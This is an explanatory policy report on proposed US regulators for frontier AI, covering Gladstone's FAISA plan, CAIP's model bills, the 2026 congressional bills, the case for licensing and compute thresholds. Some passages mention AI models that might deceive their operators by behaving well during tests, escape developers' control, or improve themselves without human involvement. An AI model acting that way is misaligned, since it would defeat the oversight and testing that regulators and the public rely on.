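# Think-tank and advocacy blueprints for a Frontier AI Systems Administration

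## The proposals and the people behind them

The Frontier AI Systems Administration (FAISA) is a proposed US federal agency that would oversee the development and release of the most capable artificial intelligence systems. Gladstone AI, a small consultancy, proposed the name in early 2024 in an action plan for the State Department. Two weeks after the plan's date, an advocacy group, the Center for AI Policy (CAIP), posted a complete draft law for an agency with almost the same name. Academics, campaigners and members of Congress have also designed regulators for the same handful of companies, some with more power than FAISA and some with much less. As of early December 2026, Congress has enacted none of these designs.

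Most of the designers are concerned with two kinds of catastrophe. People might use AI as a weapon, for instance to make a pathogen or break into critical computer systems, or developers might lose control of a system that pursues goals they never intended. The proposals mostly don't address ordinary complaints about AI, such as biased hiring software or lost jobs.

### Some terms

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the limit of what current AI can do. A general-purpose model can write software, translate a contract and answer questions about chemistry, while a narrow system does one job. The term "frontier model" is too loose for a statute, so every drafter has to choose a measurable substitute.

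The usual measure for defining a frontier model is training compute, the total number of arithmetic steps, or floating-point operations (FLOP), used to train it. In the FRONTIER Act, a House bill of July 2026, a frontier model is one that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). A single chip that performs 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second would need about 7,900 years to perform that many, while a data center with 100,000 such chips would need about 29 days. Compute is only a rough guide to what a model can do, but a developer can calculate it before training starts.

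Licensing forbids an activity unless the government has given permission in advance. A permit grants that permission for a specific activity, such as training or deploying a particular model. The United States requires advance permission for new drugs and nuclear reactors. Companies can sell most other products without it, and courts or regulators step in later if a product hurts someone.

Rulemaking is how an agency turns a statute's general words into detailed, binding rules, normally by publishing a proposal, taking public comments and then issuing a final text. Much of the content of any AI law would be decided in rulemaking, so anyone judging such a bill is partly judging rules that haven't been written yet. The FRONTIER Act, for example, would give a new Commerce Department official 180 days to write three sets of rules. One would set the minimum contents of a safety framework, a developer's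 written account of how it tests for severe risks and what it does when it finds them.

Model legislation is a complete draft law that an outside group writes for legislators to adopt or adapt. It has no legal standing, and only a member of Congress can introduce it as a bill. Before introducing a bill, members may circulate a discussion draft for comment. Once introduced, a bill gets a number beginning with "H.R." in the House or "S." in the Senate. To become law, it needs a majority in both chambers and, normally, the president's signature. Each Congress lasts two years, and bills that have not passed by the end of it lapse.

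### Gladstone AI's action plan

The State Department commissioned the plan, as VentureBeat reported at the time. The brothers Jeremie and Edouard Harris founded Gladstone with Mark Beall, a former Defense Department executive. The Harrises were running AI start-ups when OpenAI released GPT-3, a large language model, in 2020. After seeing it, they became convinced that models would keep improving as developers made them bigger. They left their company, spent a year on safety research and on briefing defense and security officials in three countries, and were teaching courses on AI risk to senior US officials a year before ChatGPT came out. The plan reflects this background in its "lines of effort", "indications and warnings" and contingency plans, and its main concern is national security.

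Work on *Defense in Depth* (Harris, Harris and Beall, 2024) began in October 2022, and the finished document is dated 26 February 2024. It describes thirteen months of work and conversations with more than two hundred people: officials in the US, British and Canadian governments, cloud companies, AI safety organizations, security experts, and formal and informal contacts inside the frontier labs. That is wide consultation for a small firm, but the people consulted did not necessarily endorse the plan, and its more drastic proposals rest on the judgment of its three authors.

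The Gladstone document is not US government policy, though it has often been linked to the State Department. According to a disclaimer on the first page, Gladstone produced it for the department's review, the authors alone are responsible for the contents, and their views do not reflect those of the department or the government. The authors add that some of their recommendations "may be flawed" and that experts should vet them.

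The plan has five lines of effort.

1. **Interim safeguards, over one to three years.** The executive branch would set up an AI Observatory to follow the field, impose a first set of "responsible AI development and adoption" (RADA) safeguards on developers, create a task force to coordinate them, and control the supply chain for advanced AI, including through export controls.
2. **Preparedness.** Agencies would form working groups, train officials, agree on what would count as a warning sign of an AI incident, and write contingency plans for particular scenarios.
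3. **Research and standards.** The government would pay for technical work on AI safety and security, and would develop standards for responsible development.
4. **Law, at four years and beyond.** Congress would create FAISA, with rulemaking and licensing powers over both development and deployment. It would also establish civil and criminal liability for harm and define emergency powers for fast-moving incidents.
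5. **International rules.** The United States would seek to put the safeguards into international law, with an International AI Agency to verify compliance and a joint regime with allies to control the supply chain.

Harris and colleagues deliberately put FAISA late in this order. They thought ordinary policymaking was too slow for the pace of AI, so they wanted the president to act first and Congress to use the time gained. The plan's four years, counted from February 2024, end in February 2028, so the agency is not overdue on that schedule.

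"Defense in depth" is the security principle of building several overlapping controls so that no single failure is fatal. The order of the lines matters to anyone who wants to adopt only the fourth. Harris and colleagues meant FAISA's rules to follow from the contingency plans in the second line, since how tightly to restrict training depends on how much warning the planners need. An agency without those plans would have to devise its own basis for its thresholds. The authors call their recommendations "semi-flexible" and accept that existing offices could take on some of the jobs they assign to new bodies.

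### The Center for AI Policy's two bills

Gladstone described an agency, and the Center for AI Policy (CAIP), a nonpartisan Washington group that worked on catastrophic risks from AI, wrote the bill to create it. CAIP posted the bill, the Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024, on 11 March. Its post, *Responsible Advanced AI Act* (2024), presents the bill as corresponding to Gladstone's fourth line of effort. In the same post, CAIP praised the 284-page Gladstone report but noted that it did not necessarily agree with every suggestion.

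The formal release of the Center for AI Policy's *Model Legislation to Ensure Safer and Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2024) followed on 9 April. CAIP lists its main provisions as permits for advanced AI, monitoring of the hardware that runs it, civil and criminal liability, protection for whistleblowers, emergency powers, and a "Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Administration" to administer them. Because the two agencies' names are nearly identical, this report uses FAISA only for Gladstone's proposal and refers to CAIP's agency by the name of its bill.

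No member of Congress ever introduced or sponsored the 2024 bill, though some online accounts say US senators introduced it. *Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024), a forum post from the day of the release, quotes a Politico Pro report that the draft was "so far without any congressional sponsors". The bill has a short title and numbered sections because model legislation is meant to look like an act of Congress. A different frontier AI bill, which a group of senators did introduce in December 2024, may have added to the confusion.

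On 29 April 2025, CAIP replaced its text with a narrower bill, the Responsible AI Act of 2025. It exempts makers of narrow AI and any developer that spends less than $1 billion on training (Center for AI Policy, 2025). Before deploying a frontier system, a developer would need independent auditors to confirm that its safeguards were adequate. A "Frontier AI Administration" would then review the audit and could demand further safeguards before granting a permit. The bill keeps provisions on hardware security, liability and emergency powers, with compensation for innocent parties affected by the emergency powers.

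The Center for AI Policy's *Model Legislation* (2025) describes itself as ambitious by the standards of Congress in mid-2025, but also as something like the minimum needed to protect humanity. Congressional offices were welcome to use any part of it, with or without credit.

By then the group was running out of money. Green-Lowe, its executive director, warned donors that CAIP would close within 30 days if no funds arrived. In *AI Policy Weekly #77*, the last issue of CAIP's newsletter, Kraus announced that the group was shutting down after two years for lack of funding, with a slim chance that new donations would revive it. In its final normal week, the staff finished an estimate of what the 2025 bill would cost government and industry. The texts and explainers still exist, so a congressional office can borrow from them. But the staff who offered to adapt the bills to each office's needs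 are gone, and a drafter should expect to do the updating alone.

### The earlier comparators

The academic starting point is *Frontier AI Regulation*, a paper that Markus Anderljung and colleagues published in July 2023. The authors came from universities, think tanks and AI companies, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The paper sets out the building blocks that later drafts reuse: safety standards, registration and reporting so that regulators can see what developers are doing, and a way to enforce compliance, possibly including licenses. It is a policy paper and contains no bill text.

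Senators introduced only one of these proposals, Mitt Romney's Preserving American Dominance in AI Act of 2024 (S. 5616). The bill had sponsors from both parties and would have set up a review office in the Commerce Department to guard against biological, chemical, nuclear and cyber threats from frontier models. Romney introduced it on 19 December 2024, about two weeks before that Congress ended, and it lapsed. Kraus lists it among the bills CAIP endorsed that never passed.

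ControlAI, a campaign group that began in London, wants governments to ban the development of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. Its brief for lawmakers reflects a much more restrictive position than most bills in Congress do.

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a Washington advocacy group, published its own blueprint in August 2026. A month later, ARI (2026) joined Consumer Reports, the Future of Life Institute and other organizations in a letter to Senate leaders. The signatories asked for binding government safety standards, mandatory independent audits, and the right of states to go further. The brief and the blueprint are advocacy documents and, like CAIP's bills, have no legal force.

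### The bills of 2026

Congress began producing serious legislative text of its own in the summer of 2026. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, circulated a discussion draft dated 2 June. The 269-page *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Obernolte and Trahan, 2026) put frontier AI governance first, in Title I, and also proposed to block state AI laws for three years. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported a safety group's complaint that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

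Seven weeks later, the frontier part became a bill, the Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting (FRONTIER) Act, H.R. 9925. *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) describes it as a stand-alone measure drawn from the larger draft. Obernolte introduced it on 23 July with five original cosponsors, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). An online commentary, *Congress moves at tech pace*, names the cosponsors as Trahan, Peters, Franklin, Subramanyam and Houchin.

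The June draft gave the central role to the director of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department office that evaluates advanced AI models. The July bill no longer mentions CAISI and gives its duties to a new Under Secretary of Commerce, as another commentary, *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, points out.

H.R. 9925 then slowed. Digital Policy Alert's entry on its introduction, *Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting Act* (2026), lists the bill as under deliberation. In late August one cosponsor, Suhas Subramanyam, was still pressing for a September markup, the committee session where members amend and vote on a bill. Kelley (2026), in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*, reports that he also wanted to add language on containing models after an incident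 involving OpenAI and the model-hosting company Hugging Face. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reports that by 17 September eleven AI bills had cleared committee and none had reached the House floor.

On 19 November, in a statement carried by Targeted News Service, Trahan released a summary of an updated FRONTIER Act and promised the full text later. Obernolte, who also sponsored the July bill, is not formally a sponsor of the new version, although Trahan has described talks between them as continuing. In this report, "FRONTIER Act" means the July bill unless preceded by "revised".

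Two rival proposals have joined it. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline of a SAFE AI Act, also on 19 November. The Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) describes a bill with required safety frameworks, incident reports, civil penalties and emergency authority over dangerous models. A discussion draft was out by early December. In the Senate, Adam Schiff announced the MONITOR Act on 3 December.

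*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three bills as they stood on 4 December. Each would put a new regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws, whereas the July FRONTIER Act would stop states from adding their own rules on frontier safety. MONITOR most resembles the Gladstone and CAIP designs because developers would need approval before releasing an advanced model. SAFE is the only one of the three with sponsors from both parties.

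Hashim and colleagues also report that the White House's "SI Force" has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. Gladstone recommended roughly this order, with executive action first and a statute afterward, though the White House may not have had Gladstone's plan in mind.

All of the bills, including H.R. 9925 and the MONITOR Act, have little time left, because any that have not passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse. Sponsors can reintroduce them in the new Congress under new numbers, and will probably revise them first. For a drafter, the 2026 bills are therefore best treated as the latest precedents, with details that may change within weeks.

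### What a drafter has to decide

Anyone who sets out to write such an agency into law faces roughly these decisions, in this order:

- whether developers need the government's permission at all, and for which steps
- which models and companies the law covers
- what goes into a permit application, and how long the agency has to answer
- who checks a developer's safety claims: government staff, or private bodies that the government licenses for the job
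- what officials may halt in an emergency, and for how long
- how the agency finds out about violations and what it can do to violators
- where in the government the agency sits, who works there and who pays
- how to word the statute so that it survives a lawsuit

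## Deciding whether developers need the government's permission

Under a licensing law, a developer must wait for an official's approval, so never getting an answer has the same effect as being refused. The Gladstone plan and both CAIP bills would require licenses for the most capable models. Of the 2026 bills, only MONITOR clearly would.

### The academic case

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) is the best-known early argument for regulating the most capable models differently from other software. Its 24 authors do not necessarily all endorse every claim. The paper begins with three problems.

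The first is unexpected capabilities. A model's average performance improves fairly smoothly as developers add computing power and data, but particular skills can appear abruptly. Some language models suddenly became able to unscramble words or answer questions in Farsi as they grew, though researchers dispute how real such jumps are. Users find more abilities after release by giving the model tools, training it on new data or telling it to reason step by step.

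Deployment safety is the second problem. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, but users keep finding prompts that get around the refusals. Many skills have both good and bad uses, so developers can't simply remove them.

The third problem is proliferation. Running a copy of a leading model costs far less than training one, so far more people can misuse a model than can build one. In February 2023 Meta let researchers apply for LLaMA's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Within a week people had posted them on several websites.

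If the paper is right about these problems, rules that apply only when a bank or hospital uses a model come too late. The paper's three building blocks (standards, reporting and enforcement) would therefore apply from development onward. Experts from industry, academia and consumer groups would write the standards, which could later become law. Whistleblowers who reported problems to the government would have legal protection.

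The paper sketches standards that tie release to the result of a risk assessment. A developer could release a model freely if testers were confident that it posed no severe risk. If the result was unclear, the developer would restrict transfers of the weights and watch the model closely for perhaps 12 months. The developer could release a model with some dangerous uses if it added safeguards such as identity checks on customers. If the developer could not reduce a severe risk with enough confidence, it would not release the model.

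The lightest compliance option is self-regulation, in which companies certify themselves against a voluntary standard. A stricter option is a supervisory authority that can demand information, inspect sites, publish violations and impose fines, as financial regulators do. Both let developers release a model without prior approval and answer for it afterward, whereas licensing requires approval first. A license to deploy would work much like drug approval. The paper also considers a license to develop, because thieves can take a model before release and companies often use new models internally first. Licenses at that stage are rarer, but the United States already requires special certification for experimental aircraft and registers laboratories that hold certain dangerous pathogens.

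Anderljung and colleagues thought licensing was warranted only for the highest-risk activities, where evidence points to large-scale harm and lighter tools look inadequate, and they did not recommend it for the models of 2023. They warned that premature rules could fix immature standards in law, slow safety research and strengthen the companies already in the lead. Anyone who cites them in support of licensing today has to show that their conditions for it are now met.

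### Testing the argument for advance permission

The argument for requiring permission needs three premises. First, some of the possible harm is irreversible; otherwise, fines and lawsuits could deal with it afterward. Second, developers do not bear the full cost of the harm; otherwise, they would have reason enough to be careful. Third, testers can recognize a dangerous capability before release; otherwise, officials would issue permits without knowing which systems were dangerous.

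How irreversible a release is depends on whether the developer publishes the model's weights. A developer can quickly change or withdraw a model it hosts on its own computers, but it can't recall published weights, since anyone may have kept a copy. Some harm is permanent either way, because withdrawing a model does nothing about a pathogen that somebody has already made with its help. The irreversibility premise is therefore strongest for open-weight releases and for theft. For hosted models, a power to order a fast shutdown could serve some of the purpose of a permit. Licensing only deployment also leaves a gap, because a model can be stolen before its developer seeks a permit.

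A company may have too little financial reason to prevent harm that far exceeds its assets. Suppose a start-up with $2 billion in assets is about to release a model that has a 1 percent chance of causing $100 billion of harm. The expected harm is $1 billion, but the company can lose at most $2 billion, so its own expected loss is $20 million. A safeguard that costs $200 million and halves the risk would save the public $500 million on average but save the company only $10 million, so a company that looks only at its own finances will skip it.

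If the company instead had $1 trillion in assets, it would face the whole $100 billion bill, and the safeguard would pay for itself, as long as courts could trace the harm to the model and make the company pay. So for the largest developers, limited assets are a smaller problem than harms that courts cannot trace and catastrophes too costly for any company to cover. For smaller firms, compulsory insurance would narrow the gap between their assets and the damage they could cause, without requiring them to get a permit.

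The weakest of the premises is that the government can recognize danger in advance, and Anderljung and colleagues supply much of the evidence against it. If capabilities can stay hidden until after release, a government tester can miss them too. The paper quotes Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, as saying that some abilities are discovered only once a million people have used a model.

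Imperfect tests would lead the agency to approve some dangerous models and delay some safe ones. Suppose that 20 models a year need permits and two of them are dangerous. The agency's tests catch 80 percent of the dangerous models and wrongly flag 10 percent of the safe ones. In an average year, the agency stops 1.6 dangerous models and delays 1.8 safe ones, and about once every two and a half years it approves a dangerous one. Permits may still be worthwhile if a single catastrophe would do more harm than many delays. But the agency would have to keep monitoring the models it had approved, and a permit should not protect the developer from later claims.

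Real error rates will differ by type of risk. A tester can have a model attack a practice computer network and see whether it breaks in. Testing whether a model would deceive its operators is harder, because a deceptive model might behave well during the test. Anderljung and colleagues likewise expected tests of controllability to be harder than tests of dangerous capabilities.

Together, the premises support a narrow license much better than a broad one. The argument for requiring a license is strongest when the developer wants to publish the model's weights and testers already know how to measure its dangerous skills. There is little reason to make a developer wait if the model is hosted and has no known dangerous skill.

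### What each tool demands of a regulator

Even if the argument for licensing is sound, a government might not be able to run the system. Guha, Lawrence and colleagues (2024), in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, examined that question for disclosure, registration, licensing and auditing. Their policy brief, Stanford HAI's *AI Regulatory Alignment* (2023), argues that licensing would need a dedicated agency, clear eligibility criteria and standards for testing models before they reach the market, all of which would take months, if not years, to set up. At worst, they argue, licensing could reduce safety, because it would most burden people with few resources, including some who do useful safety research, and leave the market to a handful of rich companies.

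Many of these concerns also apply to the lighter tools, which have practical demands of their own:

- **Disclosure** requires a list of what developers must publish and somebody able to check it. Otherwise a company can publish a flattering account of itself.
- **Registration** requires a definition precise enough for a developer to know, before training starts, whether it has to file. The agency also needs staff who understand the filings.
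- **Auditing** requires a standard to audit against, auditors with real access to the model, and a rule about who chooses and pays them.
- **Licensing** requires nearly all of the above, plus a line between yes and no and enough staff to answer on time.

The overlap is a reason for a drafter to phase the powers in. An agency that must issue licenses on its first day, before it has standards, can only approve everything or hold everything up, and Congress would have wanted neither. If the agency starts with registration and reporting, it can learn what the companies do before deciding what to forbid. The drawback is that for a year or more, it would have no power to stop the release of a dangerous model. How serious that is depends on how fast the models are improving, and in 2026 they are improving very fast.

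### A rival design without licenses

Dean W. Ball, a policy analyst who had worked on AI in the White House, rejects permits altogether in his complete draft statute, the *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025*. Its opening findings state that tort law, which lets people sue those who injure them through carelessness, suits a fast-changing technology better than "static regulations or licensure".

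The draft would impose two disclosure duties. The first would require developers to publish a document describing how their models are meant to behave. It would apply to developers with at least 25 million monthly US users whose products minors may foreseeably use, and to the maker of any language model designed mainly for children. The second covers catastrophic risk and would apply to any developer that has spent at least $1 billion on AI research and development in the previous 36 months. These developers would have to publish a safety framework that states which capability levels they consider dangerous, how they test for them, how they secure model weights, and under what conditions they would stop training or deployment.

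The draft defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk of death or serious injury to more than 100 people, or of more than $1 billion in damage. The harm must come through a weapon, a cyberattack, serious criminal conduct by the model with little human involvement, or the model's escape from control. But each developer sets its own thresholds. A developer that honestly described weak safeguards in its framework would seem to satisfy the statute, and no official could hold a model back on the grounds that the framework was too lax. The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, would enforce the publication duties with civil penalties and court orders.

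The timetable makes the difference from licensing clearer. Covered developers would have 180 days to publish their first framework. A company that planned to release a new model during that period would have 120 days after the release to comply, so the public might be using the model for four months before the company published its framework.

Ball's draft leaves liability law mostly unchanged. Under the draft, courts hearing a claim under common law, the rules judges develop case by case, should consider how the developer distributed the model and who actually controlled the system when the harm happened. For example, an open-weight developer might have no control over a copy that a stranger had altered. The draft creates no new right to sue, no new defense and no presumption for either side.

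The last part is a three-year "learning period" during which states could not impose new duties on how developers build, test or release models in four areas: algorithmic pricing, discrimination, mental health and disclosure. Disclosure includes safety assessments, so a state that wanted more information from frontier developers than Ball's statute requires might have to wait until the three years ended. States would keep their general laws and could still regulate the businesses and people who use AI.

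Ball's approach avoids the hardest problem for a licensing agency, which is predicting what a model will do. It also puts the framework duty on developers with money, against whom lawsuits are most effective. The prospect of a lawsuit may well be enough for a harmful but limited accident. It is a poor substitute for stopping the release when the risk is a pandemic or an untraceable cyberattack, because the damage could exceed the company's assets or nobody could link it to a particular model.

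### Self-regulation and the race with China

In the Gladstone plan, Harris and colleagues answer companies that say they can manage these risks themselves. They argue that competition gives frontier labs a strong, immediate reason to build bigger models and little commercial reason to fund safety work that earns nothing, though some labs do it out of genuine concern. According to Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, Amodei wrote in an essay of 30 November 2026 that even if most frontier companies operate safely, one defector is enough to put the public at risk. This is a good argument for binding rules, but it doesn't establish that the rules have to include licenses, because a supervisor that can impose large fines also binds the defector.

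The competitiveness objection is that American developers will wait for permits while Chinese ones catch up. Gladstone answers this partly by pairing domestic rules with export controls and a joint regime with allies over the chip supply chain. Harris and colleagues also thought the labs' security was too weak to stop a capable foreign thief. If so, an American lab that moves faster may also speed up its rival. Amodei would likewise combine regulation with export controls, blocks on China's remote use of data centers and better protection of model weights.

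These measures can slow a rival down, but nobody has shown that they would exactly offset the delay from a permit system. If the American lead is six months, a 30-day review takes up a sixth of it. Separate 30-day reviews for training and deployment take up a third, unless the developer can do other useful work while it waits. A drafter who takes the objection seriously should therefore care more about deadlines than about whether the statute uses the word "license".

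The Gladstone plan has no comparable answer to regulatory capture, in which the regulated companies come to steer the regulator for their own benefit. Any AI agency faces this danger, since most people who understand frontier models have worked for the companies that make them. Anderljung and colleagues list some precautions: involving a wide range of groups in rulemaking, consulting independent experts, making former officials wait before they work for companies they regulated, and rotating staff. Rotation has an obvious drawback when the agency has few experts.

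### What the federal government does in 2026

The federal government, through CAISI, already has voluntary agreements with major developers to test frontier models for cyber, biological and chemical risks before release, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). The practice began under the Biden administration.

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order called "Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security". Companies that choose to take part would give the government access to "covered frontier models" up to 30 days before wider release (Washington Examiner, *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access*, 2026). The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) highlights the classified benchmarks that the National Security Agency would administer. The order expressly creates no "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance,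 or permitting requirement" (quoted in Built In, *Trump's AI Oversight Executive Order, Explained*). The White House also denied on social media that it was conducting oversight of AI models (Daily, Halse and colleagues, *White House Issues Executive Order on AI Innovation and Security*, 2026).

News reports describe tighter government control over model releases. *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026) reports that later in June the administration asked OpenAI to stagger the release of its GPT-5.6 model, with the government approving access customer by customer. CNBC then reported, in *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), that officials were deciding which companies and other bodies could use the newest models, a choice Anthropic and OpenAI had made themselves until then. CNBC relied on two unnamed people, and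 a White House official told the network that the administration does not provide approvals for private companies' releases. In September, Reuters relayed a report that the White House wanted US systems secured before OpenAI and Anthropic shared models with British testers (*White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers*, Deccan Chronicle, 2026).

The official denials and the reports may both be accurate. A request is not a legal requirement, so a developer can in principle refuse one, but it may not feel free to. The nonprofit Protect Democracy argues that this administration has already retaliated against AI companies that set limits on the use of their technology (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*).

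The criteria behind the requests are secret. The White House says it finalized a voluntary review framework on 1 August, 60 days after the order. It had not published it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Protect Democracy sued for the framework under the Freedom of Information Act on 1 September, and on 30 October the government replied that it was withholding all 30 records it had found, 60 pages in total. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) summarizes the government's index, which lists a seven-page "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" dated 31 July. The government cited exemptions for classified information, material protected by other statutes, and privileged internal documents.

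The government tests models before release with the developers' consent, and the order creates no license. But the evidence for customer-by-customer approvals comes from press reports. Outsiders don't know what standard officials apply or what happens to a company that refuses.

A drafter should compare licensing with this baseline as well as with a free market. Even if a statute made permission compulsory, it could protect developers more than they are protected now if it included published criteria, a deadline and a right of appeal. Even without licensing, secrecy can favor big companies. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, points out that the companies that have read the rules are large, while open-source developers were mostly left out of the preview. A coalition from the left and the right wants the framework published.

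### Amodei's outline and the charge of capture

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) rejects a general pause in AI development and offers five principles for a federal law. Companies would assess the risks whenever they began training a new frontier model or using one internally. Government agencies, or private bodies they license, would test the models. Outside evaluators would work inside each company with roughly the same access as an employee. A "speed limit" would keep AI from improving itself without human involvement, and the law would moderate how fast capabilities advance across the industry.

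After the tests, the government could block a model's training, internal use or commercial release if the risk to the public was unacceptable. This control would start earlier than a deployment license and would cover even models that the company never intends to sell. Stanton reports that Amodei wants a defined administrative process for such decisions, to prevent arbitrary or secret ones.

A power to block still differs from a license because, if the agency is late, the developer can go ahead instead of having to wait. A blocking power therefore hinders innovation less but relies more on the agency to notice problems in time. A company could finish its tests on Monday and release on Tuesday, before anyone had read the results. A drafter who prefers this design needs a notice period, for instance 30 days in which the agency can object and after which the developer may proceed. If the agency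 could keep extending the period, the blocking power would become a license in practice.

Under the speed limit, a company that trained a model much more capable than its predecessors would have to wait before using it to help build the next one. Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a 14-day wait, but Amodei suggests 60 to 90 days for the law (Parekh 2026, in *AI*). The company has also postponed training its next model from November to January. These steps show that some waiting is feasible for a leading lab, but not that the lab would accept the longer wait if its rivals did not have to.

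*Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) describes the plan's reception outside Anthropic as chilly. In September, Amodei had acknowledged in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that Anthropic's support for regulation gets it accused of regulatory capture. Karpf (2026) replied to that essay in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objecting that Anthropic was winning the AI race and preparing to sell shares to the public, and asking whether the industry should be allowed to regulate itself.

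Some of the outline does not fit the charge well. A company seeking to protect itself would normally want one weak federal law that overrode state laws and shielded it from lawsuits. Amodei wants federal law to be mainly a minimum that states could exceed in most areas, and he would not let compliance excuse a company from liability. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, strongly agrees with him on both points, though he considers Anthropic's own best safety practices woefully inadequate.

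Other parts fit it better. Mandatory tests and resident evaluators cost a large company a small share of its revenue but could cost a new entrant a large share, unless the law exempts small developers. The limit on the industry's pace deserves the closest look, because if every company had to slow down by the same amount, the leader would keep its lead, and Amodei runs a company with a good claim to being the leader.

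## Setting the threshold for regulation

An AI law needs a trigger, a fact about a model or its developer that makes the law apply. Ideally, the trigger would cover dangerous models, exempt the rest, and let companies know in advance whether the law applies to them. No known measure does all of this well, and the blueprints set very different thresholds. For example, a model with 405 billion parameters (another word for weights) was large by the standards of 2024. Gladstone's example rules would treat such a model as too dangerous to train, CAIP's 2024 bill would require monthly tests, and the FRONTIER Act would not cover it.

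### What a law can measure

Most of the proposals start with training compute, which a developer can calculate in two ways. The first is roughly 6 × parameters × training tokens, where tokens are the word fragments in the training text. The 6 comes from about two operations per parameter to process each token and about four more to calculate how the parameter should change. The second multiplies the number of chips by the operations each chip sustains per second and by the length of the training run in seconds. If the two results are far apart, an inspector can ask the developer to explain the difference.

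The Institute for Law & AI's *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* gives several reasons why regulators like to measure training compute, besides developers' ability to estimate it in advance. Nobody can train a model without compute, and officials can verify the amount afterward. Cutting-edge training also costs millions of dollars, so a high threshold exempts universities and small companies.

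But compute measures only the amount of calculation used in training, and a model's capabilities also depend on its data, design and training method. Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn, in *Beyond FLOPs*, point to distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one and gets powerful capabilities with a fraction of the compute. They also discuss mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. If such a model has 600 billion parameters but uses 40 billion per token, only the 40 billion count in the formula. Training it on 15 trillion tokens then takes 3.6 × 10²⁴ operations, a fifteenth of what a conventional model of the same size would need.

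Some developers might also stop training just short of the threshold to avoid regulation. Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn worry that the resulting models would be more error-prone than fully trained ones.

Even how to count compute is open to dispute. A statute has to settle, for instance, whether to include abandoned training runs or the compute a developer uses to generate practice problems for the model. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) found only two public sets of guidelines for such questions, one from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. The paper covers cost as well as compute, so a threshold based on spending doesn't avoid the problem.

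A benchmark score is closer to what the law is meant to regulate. MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), for example, is a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, with four options per question, so random guessing scores about 25 percent. But developers can't test a model before it exists, so they can't use a score to find out before a training run whether they need permission. A developer can also easily lower a score by prompting the model badly or training it to fail certain questions, and exam questions that leak into the training data raise it. A fixed threshold score becomes outdated quickly as small, cheap models start to reach it. And a general knowledge exam is weak evidence of whether a model could help someone make a pathogen.

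*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) argues that frontier AI statutes should cover large developers instead of particular models or uses. If the threshold is based on spending, compliance is fairly easy to audit because companies already keep accounts. Such a threshold still covers a large developer that finds a cheap way to train a dangerous model, but it misses a small developer that does the same. Spending also depends on commercial arrangements. A developer that rents chips at a discount from a cloud company that part-owns it will report less spending than a rival that pays full price, even if their models are identical.

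The most direct trigger is demonstrated capability, such as breaking into a practice computer network without help. This trigger remains valid when training gets cheaper. However, someone must build and run a test for each danger, and a model may fail only because it was given poor tools or instructions. A law with only this trigger could not impose duties before training, but Anderljung and colleagues wanted oversight to begin during development.

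Researchers who favor compute thresholds mostly accept these limits. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) recommends using compute to select models for notification and then testing, and using the test results to decide which safeguards the models need. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* argues more simply that regulators should focus on the world's most advanced models and that compute identifies them. *The Limits of Thresholds*, by the AI company Cohere, disagrees, arguing that factors other than compute affect capability and that factors other than capability affect risk. Cohere has a commercial interest in the question, but both points are true. They are strong objections to a law that bans or licenses models on compute alone, but much weaker objections to one that uses compute to choose which models to test.

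### Gladstone's example tiers

The full Gladstone plan gives an example with four tiers, in which Tier 2 begins at 10²³ FLOP, Tier 3 at 10²⁴ and Tier 4 at 10²⁵. Developers of Tier 2 models would also have to run the MMLU benchmark, and a score of 70 percent would move a model to Tier 3. The plan treats a leak of Tier 3 weights as irreversible and a possible threat to national security, so developers would have to guard the weights and, in practice, could not publish them. Tier 4 is for models that the plan classes as too dangerous to develop for now, because their developers might lose control of them.

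Developers could also enter Tier 3 voluntarily. The plan would make developers liable for harm their models caused, but would give those that accepted the Tier 3 rules some protection from that liability. A developer that thought its own model was dangerous would then have a reason to enter Tier 3, so the agency would have less need for a low threshold.

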